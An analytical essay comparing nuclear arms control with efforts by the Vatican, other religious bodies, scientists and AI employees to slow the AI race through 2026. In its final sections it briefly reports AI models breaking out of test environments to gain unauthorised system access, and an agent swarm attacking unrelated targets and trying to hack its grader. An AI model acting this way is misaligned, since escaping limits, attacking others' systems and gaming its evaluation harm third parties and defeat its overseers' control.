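A complete halt to nuclear tests restricts warhead designers more than a partial one. Kristensen and colleagues think China would probably need new test explosions to develop significantly different warheads, although it could make do with tested designs, computer simulations and experiments with little or no nuclear yield. In 1957 Linus Pauling petitioned for an end to all tests, but the nuclear powers did not sign such a ban until 1996.

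### Warheads and the 1972 agreements

The next table gives approximate numbers of warheads in military stockpiles. The US government has declassified the older American figures, while the older Soviet ones are outside estimates.

| | 1963 | 1972 | 1986 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 28,000 | 26,500 | 23,000 | 3,700 |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 4,000 | 14,500 | 40,000 | 4,400 |

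The figures for 2026 come from researchers at the Federation of American Scientists. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the world total at about 70,300 warheads at its 1986 peak and 12,187 at the beginning of 2026. These totals are higher than the table's because they include other countries and retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

Neither the test ban nor the agreements of 1972 limited warheads, and the combined American and Soviet stockpile nearly doubled between 1963 and 1986. All of the net growth was Soviet. The American stockpile shrank as the United States retired older, mostly shorter-range weapons, but the number of American long-range warheads that could reach Soviet territory increased.

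Alongside the ABM Treaty, the two governments agreed in 1972 to a five-year freeze on their numbers of long-range missile launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes. (Gronlund writes that they cut their offensive weapons to 6,000 each, but that limit dates from a treaty signed in 1991.) The agreement didn't limit how many warheads each missile carried, so a country with 1,000 launchers could go from 1,000 warheads to 3,000 by fitting three to each missile. Both countries added many warheads this way.

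Multiple warheads also made striking first more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use up its whole force to destroy half of its rival's. With three, it could destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. The freeze on launchers therefore still allowed a form of competition that made a crisis more dangerous.

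### What limits on defences may have prevented

The case that the ABM Treaty slowed the race is stronger, but it depends on weapons that nobody built. Frank von Hippel attributed thousands of extra American warheads to just 64 interceptors around Moscow. If he is right, nationwide defences on both sides might have caused a much larger build-up than the actual one. But the United States kept adding warheads to its missiles after the treaty capped Soviet defences, so it must have had other reasons as well.

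Defences might also have stayed small without the treaty, because the technology worked poorly and many scientists opposed it. Gronlund reports that 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had pledged by May 1986 to refuse money from Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative.

The United States' withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 provides a partial test. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) think that Russia is modernising its forces partly because its leaders have long believed that American defences could threaten its ability to retaliate. Russia's new weapons include a hypersonic glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which would both be harder to intercept than an ordinary warhead.

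The withdrawal did not affect the number of warheads in the same way. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, so the present increase began in about 2017, fifteen years after the withdrawal. The end of the treaty seems to have influenced what kinds of weapons Russia built more than how many. This episode is weak evidence about the Cold War, however, because American defences are still limited and many experts doubt that they work.

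### Whether the race moved or became easier to stop

One reading of these figures is that the agreements moved the race into areas they did not restrict. Testing went underground, and the two sides competed over warheads per missile instead of the number of missiles. Governments find it easiest to accept limits on what they need least, and can then spend the money on whatever the limits don't cover. The number of American underground tests barely changed between 1963 and 1964, which fits this reading well.

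Another argument is that the agreements gave the two governments habits of cooperation that made later cuts possible. The best evidence is about verification. The joint experiment of 1988, which cleared the way for both governments to ratify the 150-kiloton limit, also showed that seismometers could measure a test from a distance, as Moscow had insisted. Washington had wanted to rely on a cable in a shaft near the bomb. Decades earlier, Teller had encouraged the argument that a country could hide a test in a large cavity, and American scientists rebutted it in the 1990s. Gronlund thinks that a 1995 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, strongly influenced President Clinton's decision to sign a complete test ban.

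The late timing of the cuts counts against this reading. Kristensen and colleagues note that the overwhelming majority of the warhead reductions came in the 1990s, more than 25 years after the test ban and mostly after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Up to 1986, the figures fit the idea of a displaced race much better. Experience with inspections helps explain how the two governments could cut their arsenals with some confidence once they had other reasons to stop competing, but it doesn't explain those reasons.

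Counts can't measure how much an agreement slowed the race, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. If the two countries would have carried out 1,500 tests after 1963 without the test ban, instead of the actual 1,177, then the treaty prevented 323. But Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs' support partly by promising extensive underground testing, so the two countries might have carried out only 1,000 tests without the treaty, in which case it added 177.

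The counts rule out some stronger claims, such as that the 1963 treaty ended tests of new weapons or that the 1972 agreements capped the arsenals.

### The race in 2026

The halt in testing is the most durable form of restraint. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990, the United States in September 1992 and China in July 1996, and North Korea is the only country known to have tested since 1998. Law alone can't explain the halt, because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which forbids all nuclear explosions, is not in force. It has 188 signatories but lacks nine of the ratifications it needs, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

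The halt in testing is under strain. The United States accuses China of a nuclear explosion in June 2020 with a force of about 10 tons of TNT, less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb's. China denies it. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), calls the monitoring data inconclusive and says President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, quotes the UN's disarmament chief warning that new tests could lead other countries to test too and set off an arms race.

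Diplomacy on nuclear testing has been contradictory. In October, the US mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Yet the United States, Britain and France had proposed talks in May on better ways to detect very small tests.

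Limits on American and Russian long-range weapons have fared worse. New START, a 2010 treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for a year, but the United States refused. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reports that the Kremlin said at the end of September that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday".

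Russia appears to have stayed within the old limits so far, which suggests that some restraint can outlast a treaty. But it has released no data on its deployed warheads since September 2022, when it reported 1,549, one below the limit. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent by loading more warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. Loading the bombers would take hours or days, the submarines months, and the land-based missiles several years. Each government therefore has less reason than before to be confident that the other is holding back.

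*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026) counts about 9,745 usable warheads worldwide, some 130 more than a year earlier, although part of the increase comes from a revised estimate for Russia. The total including retired warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired ones.

China has the fastest-growing arsenal. It has about 620 warheads, up from about 600 a year earlier, and has built three large new missile silo fields. In 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s, and it now expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Such projections can be badly wrong. In 1984 American intelligence thought that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. China never joined the American-Soviet limits or the accompanying data exchanges, so its growth is consistent with the idea that such limits and exchanges restrain governments. But it also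 started with a much smaller force. Even 1,500 warheads by 2035, the highest Pentagon projection, would be less than half of the present American stockpile.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and their statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out one possible change, which is that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

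## What religious bodies have done about the AI race

Trump and Xi, two of the three leaders who met in Shenzhen, also govern the countries that lead in artificial intelligence. Religious bodies have worked on AI for only about a decade, mostly through meetings, statements and signatures. AI also has no equivalent of a nuclear test that outsiders can detect and count. It is therefore much easier to show who listened to religious bodies than what they changed.

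### The Minerva Dialogues and the Rome Call

The Vatican began meeting technology executives privately in 2016, when it first hosted the Minerva Dialogues, a yearly gathering in Rome of engineers, business leaders, philosophers and theologians. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, has taken part. In March 2023 Pope Francis urged the participants to judge new technologies by whether they respected human dignity. The talks are informal and closed, as Pugwash's were, but they do not bring together rival governments. There is no public evidence that any of the talks changed a product or a schedule.

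On 28 February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The academy, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian innovation ministry signed the public statement, endorsing six principles for AI systems: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Signing was voluntary, and the text provided for no inspectors or penalties. The networking company Cisco joined in 2024.

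The Rome Call singled out facial recognition as a technology that needed regulation, so it is a fair test of whether signing changed what a company did. IBM, a signatory, stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software in June 2020. Its chief executive wrote to Congress during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, saying that the company opposed mass surveillance and racial profiling. Two days later Amazon, which was not among the Rome Call's first signatories, suspended police use of its own software. The protests explain both decisions better than the Rome Call does.

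None of the six principles concerns speed. In February 2023 Microsoft launched a search engine that used an OpenAI model, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "The race starts today." This did not break any promise Microsoft had made in Rome, since a company can try to be transparent and impartial while hurrying to beat its rivals.

### Other faiths

Religious leaders outside the Catholic Church have also signed the Rome Call. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed it at the Vatican in January 2023, four weeks before Nadella's announcement. The archbishop of Canterbury signed in April 2024, and leaders from several Asian traditions, including Buddhism, signed in Hiroshima that July. This breadth makes it harder to dismiss the principles as Catholic doctrine. But a text that so many faiths and companies accept probably leaves out whatever they disagree about.

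Some religious groups have asked for a narrower measure, a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In 2014 the Dutch peace group PAX collected signatures for such a ban from dozens of religious leaders, including the South African archbishop Desmond Tutu. The ban is closer to what the old nuclear campaigns asked for, because a government that accepted it would know which weapons it had to give up.

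American evangelicals probably have better access to a Republican administration than the pope does, but they have been less willing to ask for slower AI development. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, asked leaders in 2023 to develop and regulate AI with great care. In May 2025 two evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump that they did not want the AI revolution to slow down, but that they opposed building autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knew how to control. Both wishes would be hard to grant if the leading companies are competing to build such machines.

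### From Francis to Leo

In December 2023, Francis also called for a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. In June 2024 he told the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. The Holy See was an observer in the negotiations for the Council of Europe's AI convention. The Council adopted the convention in May 2024, making it the first binding treaty on AI. But the negotiations had begun before Francis's appeal, and the treaty exempts national security, one of the main reasons states give for racing.

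In January 2025 Pope Francis approved *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note on artificial and human intelligence. The note warned that autonomous weapons could set off a destabilising arms race. Catholic News Service's *Pope* describes it as background to the early statements of Francis's successor.

Leo XIV became pope in May 2025 and within days called AI one of the biggest challenges facing humanity. His early concerns were broader than the AI race. In June, he raised concerns about children's intellectual and neurological development in a message to business leaders, policymakers and researchers at a conference in Rome, according to The Star's *Pope warns of AI risks to young brains* (2025).

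### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII published *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on the condition of factory workers. The new encyclical is 82 pages long, according to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. Much of it is about work, children, inequality and truth. In a passage quoted by PBS, Leo writes that greater profits cannot justify choices that "systematically sacrifice jobs".

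Pope Leo's main image for the race is the Tower of Babel, the biblical story of a people who tried to build a tower to heaven and ended in confusion. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) summarises his warning that the race could become a new Babel, an achievement that concentrates power and reduces people to data. He contrasts Babel with Nehemiah, who rebuilt the ruined walls of Jerusalem by giving each person a part of the work. The two stories differ in how people build and for whom, and neither is an argument against building.

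Leo's demand that the world "disarm" AI is similar. At the launch on 25 May, he said he had chosen this strong word deliberately because the moment needed words that would attract attention. In the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he explains that AI must be "freed from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". A government can disarm in the usual sense by destroying weapons that inspectors can count. It is much less clear what a company would have to do to free its software from a logic of domination, or how a rival could tell that it had.

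In the same address Leo recalled the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament, then said that AI, "like nuclear energy", must serve everyone and the common good. These two comparisons point to different policies. The Holy See wants states to abolish nuclear weapons, whereas states may use nuclear energy under safeguards. Leo's view of AI as a whole is closer to the comparison with nuclear energy. In an October speech quoted in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026), he cited two passages of the encyclical in support of a duty to guide, change and, when necessary, reject AI's applications, but he did not extend that duty to rejecting the technology itself.

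Commentators differ slightly on the pope's position on speed. The Associated Press reported in September that he had called for a slowdown as well as robust regulation. The Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* says that he urges people to build together and assures them of a better result even if the work goes more slowly. On this second reading, he accepts delay as a consequence of cooperation. Both versions are less definite than the "halt" the American bishops asked for in 1983, which let readers check whether a government had complied.

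Leo addressed his appeal to the whole human family, so he was not asking one country to disarm alone. John XXIII did the same in 1963, but his encyclical coincided with negotiations on a test ban that the two governments could sign. There were no comparable negotiations when Leo made his appeal.

### Reactions to the encyclical

Pope Leo presented his own encyclical, which popes do not normally do, beside Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies in the race. Olah said AI developers needed to work with "those who can see what we, from inside, cannot", according to TheWrap. Leo thanked him and accepted his invitation "to walk together". The Vatican also created a commission on AI.

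JD Vance, the US vice president and a Catholic convert, called the encyclical "profound". The Catholic commentator Christopher Hale pointed out on PBS that it was far from Vance's position in February 2025, when Vance told a European audience to talk less about guardrails and more about innovation. There is no sign that Vance changed his policy. TheWrap noted that the administration was already considering an executive order on AI regulation, so it would be hard to credit the pope with any rules that came soon after the encyclical.

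David Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, agreed with Leo that AI must serve humanity, but asked how anyone could stop governments from using sweeping powers over AI to censor and control citizens. The National (2026) also reports that the policy analyst Adam Thierer thought the encyclical overlooked people's ability to "muddle through" and overcome adversity. Sacks's objection is more serious for anyone who wants to slow a race, since someone would have to enforce the limits. It is also close to Leo's worry about concentrated power. Thierer's argument depends on mistakes being survivable, which people who fear a catastrophe dispute.

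The disagreement with the White House became public in September. According to Christian (2026), in *Experts*, Trump told the UN General Assembly on the 22nd that he planned to rename AI "superintelligence" and "to encourage it, not rein it in". In a post, he also called concerns about AI safety a "HOAX" and a "SICK conspiracy". A White House official told Axios that Trump meant Democrats were using the issue to win votes before the midterm elections. If so, he was questioning his opponents' motives more than the danger, but voters could hardly have known that from the post alone.

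On 28 September, on a flight home from France, reporters asked Pope Leo what the United States and China should do to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe. He said he was not in "panic mode" but that the experts' concerns were not "fake news" and people should take them seriously. Associated Press' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) adds that the Vatican had been hearing since May from people who wanted to join a wider conversation about AI. *Pope Leo rejects AI "fake news" claims* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Leo welcomed the chipmaker Nvidia's new software for securing AI agents but complained that the company's head, Jensen Huang, wanted no limits or government regulation.

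In these remarks Leo relied more on the experts' authority than on his own. He had said at the launch that the Church has no technical answers. Relying on experts may be a sensible way to persuade people, given how churchgoing Catholics seem to have responded to the science in *Laudato Si'*. It also makes his argument vulnerable when politicians attack the experts, as Trump had just done.

Company executives had easier access to the president that week than the Vatican did. The night before Leo spoke, Trump had dinner with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had joined other company leaders in calling for a slowdown. The White House said they discussed Americans' concerns about AI and how to keep the country dominant in it. The Vatican may influence Washington through executives like Amodei, if it does so at all, but there is no evidence that he was speaking on its behalf.

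### From principles to institutions

Leo became more specific on 30 October, when he spoke at a Vatican meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life organised with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology and had welcomed the encyclical. The Vatican's new commission could also question experts there. Leo said that the principles were already known and that the "most urgent" task was to identify international institutions that could put them into practice. According to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), he asked for shared standards, independent oversight and ways to challenge decisions about AI and remedy any harm.

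He also criticised people who regard AI "merely as a race to be won", because they forget those left behind. His proposals for oversight probably matter more to the race than this criticism, because independent inspectors could give rivals reason to trust each other. But Leo did not say which institution should do the inspecting, or how it would get access to a company's computers or a Chinese laboratory. His speech also partly answers Sacks, since people would be able to challenge the overseers' decisions.

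The Holy See had already stressed international cooperation on AI in July, according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI*. On 2 December Pope Leo encouraged Nobel Peace Prize winners to help make AI "an instrument of peace". They were in Rome for a summit on nuclear weapons, climate change and AI, according to Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates*.

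### Whether the Vatican could mediate

Some of Leo's supporters want him to do more than speak. National Catholic Register's *Can Pope Leo Help Stop the ‘AI Arms Race’?* sets out three possibilities: a global summit, talks at the Vatican between American and Chinese AI companies, and quiet diplomacy by the Holy See.

Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who has advised the Vatican, thinks the Catholic Church may be the only institution that can lead the moral discussion. His reason is that no other religion is both large enough and centrally organised. The Holy See also has no AI industry to protect. Will Jones, who leads the Future of Life Institute's work with religions, argues that the Church has played this role before, by fostering cooperation against nuclear proliferation and human cloning.

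Jones's examples are weaker than they sound. John XXIII may only have hastened the 1963 test ban talks. The Holy See supported a complete ban on cloning, but the United Nations could agree only on a non-binding declaration in 2005, and 34 countries voted against it. John Paul II's mediation between Argentina and Chile over islands in the Beagle Channel is a better precedent. Both governments accepted his mediation in 1979 and signed a treaty in 1984. But both countries were mostly Catholic and had asked for his help.

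Nothing similar has happened with AI. Paolo Carozza, a professor of international law at Notre Dame and co-chairman of Meta's Oversight Board, said the chances of meaningful international agreements looked "very poor". Victor Gaetan, who writes about Vatican diplomacy, did not expect the encyclical to lead to mediation, "certainly not this year", and so far it has not. He saw no evidence that either Washington or Beijing wanted to negotiate restraint, and thought only a disaster might compel them to.

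The two camps disagree mainly about whether it is worth preparing for a mediation that neither government has requested. Green himself said that China was "absolutely not willing" to listen to the pope and that cooperation would not happen until this changed. Carozza was judging the prospects of any agreement, whoever brokered it. Charles Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America, thinks the preparation is worthwhile. He argues that Leo calls for cooperation because it is the best option, even if an unlikely one, and that the Cold War shows rivals can cooperate when the danger is great enough.

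Beijing has several reasons to be wary of the Holy See. The two have no formal diplomatic relations, and the Holy See is one of the few states that recognise Taiwan. They have also quarrelled over who appoints Catholic bishops in China. They made a provisional agreement on appointments in 2018, but in 2023 the Chinese authorities installed a bishop in Shanghai without papal approval. The two sides still renewed the agreement in 2024 for four years, so "absolutely not willing" is too strong a description of the relationship as a whole. China negotiates with the Vatican about Chinese Catholics because it wants to control them, but it has much less reason to let an American pope intervene in a dispute about its national power.

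Meanwhile, the two governments have started to talk without a mediator. When Xi visited Washington in September, he and Trump agreed to explore a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News (2026). Such a system would not limit what either country develops, so Gaetan's point largely stands. But because the governments are already talking directly, a Vatican channel would add less than Pugwash did in 1957.

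Leo tried this kind of diplomacy when he offered the Vatican as neutral ground for talks between Russia and Ukraine, but he later said that the Holy See lacked the political leverage to bring them together. Talks between American and Chinese companies might be easier to arrange, because neither government would have to make a formal concession. The Chinese participants would still need their government's permission, as Soviet scientists did.

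### Attention, access, commitments and delay

The table sorts the results by how much each would matter to a race.

| Result | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Attention | Strong: news coverage around the world, Vance's praise and replies from critics in Washington |
| Access | Strong for American companies and the G7, very weak for China |
| Changed commitments | Companies signed the Rome Call's general principles, but there is no documented case of a frontier lab changing its safety policy because of a religious appeal |
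| Delayed work | No documented case |

Attention is the easiest of these to document and the least informative, since most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before Leo published anything. Access is more valuable. A Vatican official who knows the people running a company can learn what worries them and reach them quickly in an emergency. Such contacts can also become useful long after they are made, as the American scientists' friendship with Velikhov did, so it is too early to conclude that the Vatican's have failed.

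If the appeal changed a company's commitments, it would leave evidence, such as a record of executives discussing it before they acted. Historians have this kind of evidence for Gorbachev's decision to separate missile cuts from missile defence. Companies keep such records private, so the appeal could influence them without outsiders knowing. The calls for a slowdown in the summer and autumn of 2026 came after the encyclical, but the people who made them had their own technical reasons. A delayed release would be easier to observe than a private change of mind, but companies delay releases for many reasons, and a company that cited the pope might be hiding a less flattering reason.

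### Borrowed legitimacy

Companies may gain more from these events than they give. When regulators, customers or recruits ask whether a company is responsible, an executive who has appeared beside the pope can point to the event, and appearing there does not delay the company's work. Critics call this ethics washing. The Rome Call is open to the charge because signatories get the credit at once and nobody checks what they do later. Anthropic promised nothing in return for Olah's place at the launch. Such events could even speed up the race, if a good reputation helps a company hire engineers and avoid regulation.

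The Vatican's defenders can reply that refusing to meet the companies would also have drawbacks, because Church officials would know less about the technology and executives would hear mainly from investors and one another. Olah argued similarly when he said that insiders miss things outsiders can see. Public promises also give employees and journalists something to quote when a company breaks them. Leo's criticism of Huang shows that he is willing to challenge a powerful company, although criticising one whose founder had shared his platform would be a harder test of his independence.

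This reply justifies private conversations better than public ceremonies. Church officials can learn from executives without being photographed with them, and a promise as general as "transparency" is hard to quote against anyone. The Vatican could ask the companies for something outsiders can check, such as an independent safety test before each major release, and stop appearing with companies that refuse. It would not have to break with the companies, as Pugwash did with Cyrus Eaton.

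## What scientists and AI employees have done about the AI race

Church officials can ask a company to slow down, but the people who build the technology can stop building it. In 1974, biologists paused some of their own experiments, and AI researchers often cite that pause as a model.

### The biologists' pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a method called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter in *Science* and *Nature*. They said they would put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria, and they asked colleagues everywhere to do the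 same.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The rules ranged from ordinary lab practice to sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. A few experiments stayed off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of American biomedical research, made detailed rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them over the following years, after the feared infections did not appear.

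As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the pause. It was narrow and short, few laboratories could do the experiments, and nobody was yet selling a product made this way. Cheating also had little point, because academic biologists compete for credit and would have had to publish their results to get any. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a model without revealing how or when the model was trained.

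The pause did not restrain states. Soviet scientists came to Asilomar while their government was setting up a large secret biological weapons programme, which went on to use genetic engineering. Berg doubted that the method would work in industry. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, he wrote that scientists at public institutions had to act early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

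### Appeals from outside the companies

The Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar in January 2017. One of the resulting principles was that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk both signed the principles and later ran companies in the AI race.

In an open letter in March 2023, the institute asked all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and observed by all the key companies, which would have addressed a company's fear of stopping alone. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading laboratory announced a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training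 GPT-5, but he presented this as its existing schedule and criticised the letter. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that year.

At the start of 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was still critical of such appeals. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he complained that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had demanded "extreme actions" without the evidence to justify them. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he explained that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying their dangers, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable technical objection, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason not to stop, since it had released its first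 chatbot only days before the 2023 letter.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the institute published in October 2025, went further. Its signatories asked for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it, but the heads of the leading companies did not. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*).

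A smaller group has tried private diplomacy. Since October 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Western and Chinese scientists, including Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help. Yao has some standing with the Chinese leadership, since Xi Jinping wrote to him that June to praise his work. But there is no public evidence that he or anyone else has got the red lines into Chinese policy, and the American companies have been moving towards crossing the one on self-improvement.

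Pugwash has worked mainly on military uses of AI. In 2013 it helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, alongside PAX, and governments have since discussed autonomous weapons at length without agreeing on a binding ban. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, call for AI researchers to do the kind of technical work for arms control that physicists did for nuclear treaties. They cite the 1987 missile treaty, under which inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Experts did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody has a comparable measurement for a dangerous AI system, and that methods for examining the inside of a model are too immature to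 settle disagreements between experts.

Their case for researchers doing this work is stronger than their account of the nuclear precedent. They credit arms control with reducing past catastrophic risks, but the combined American and Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986. Their proposal is about armed forces, so it would not directly slow a race between companies.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

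By the summer of 2026, warnings were coming from inside the AI companies. Huamani reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 28 July that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had published an open letter that day.

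The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) now has 1,171 signatories. They wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. These tools would make it possible to slow development later if necessary, which is a weaker request than the call to slow it described in ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

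None of the letter's signatories promised to refuse any work if the government ignored them, unlike the biologists of 1974 or the 6,500 scientists and engineers who pledged to refuse money for Reagan's missile defence programme. The letter may still have changed what the companies expected of one another. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge is useful in a trust dilemma, because a company that would hold back if its rivals did has to know that they would do the same.

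The signatories included Amodei, four of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the letter was not simply pressure from employees on their managers.

### A resignation and four endorsements

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Huamani reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He told Mills (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that people under pressure to race have to cut corners. Giving up his shares made the warning more credible, since he lost money by issuing it, although he had been at Anthropic for only about four months, according to the blogger paddo (*I Agree With Jacob*, 2026).

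Safety researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but when Coxon resigned from Anthropic, senior colleagues who had kept their jobs publicly agreed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping models under control, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) credits the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill.

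Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his September essay. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. He proposed three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
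- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, timed the replies. Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed ninety minutes after that, and Hassabis said in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Within nine hours, the heads of four rival laboratories had endorsed a slower pace in principle.

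### Whether employees changed the executives' minds

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his position. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He did not cite the employees' letter or Coxon's resignation.

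Amodei could have written his 3,800-word essay in the four days after Coxon resigned, but he probably had much of the plan earlier, since he had signed a letter on the same subject in July. He reused the letter's title and linked to it, but this doesn't show that the other 1,170 signatories persuaded him. paddo quotes him telling CNN the day after the essay, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Yet Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

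Possible influence is easier to trace at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the July letter. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the company then published his proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, which Altman called the most important thing it had published in a while. By the end of November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were also arguing for shared limits. Historians look for this kind of sequence when they trace an idea from an adviser to a decision. But a chief scientist has much more access to the chief executive than an ordinary employee does. All three men could also see the same results from their models, so Altman and Brockman may have reached their view independently.

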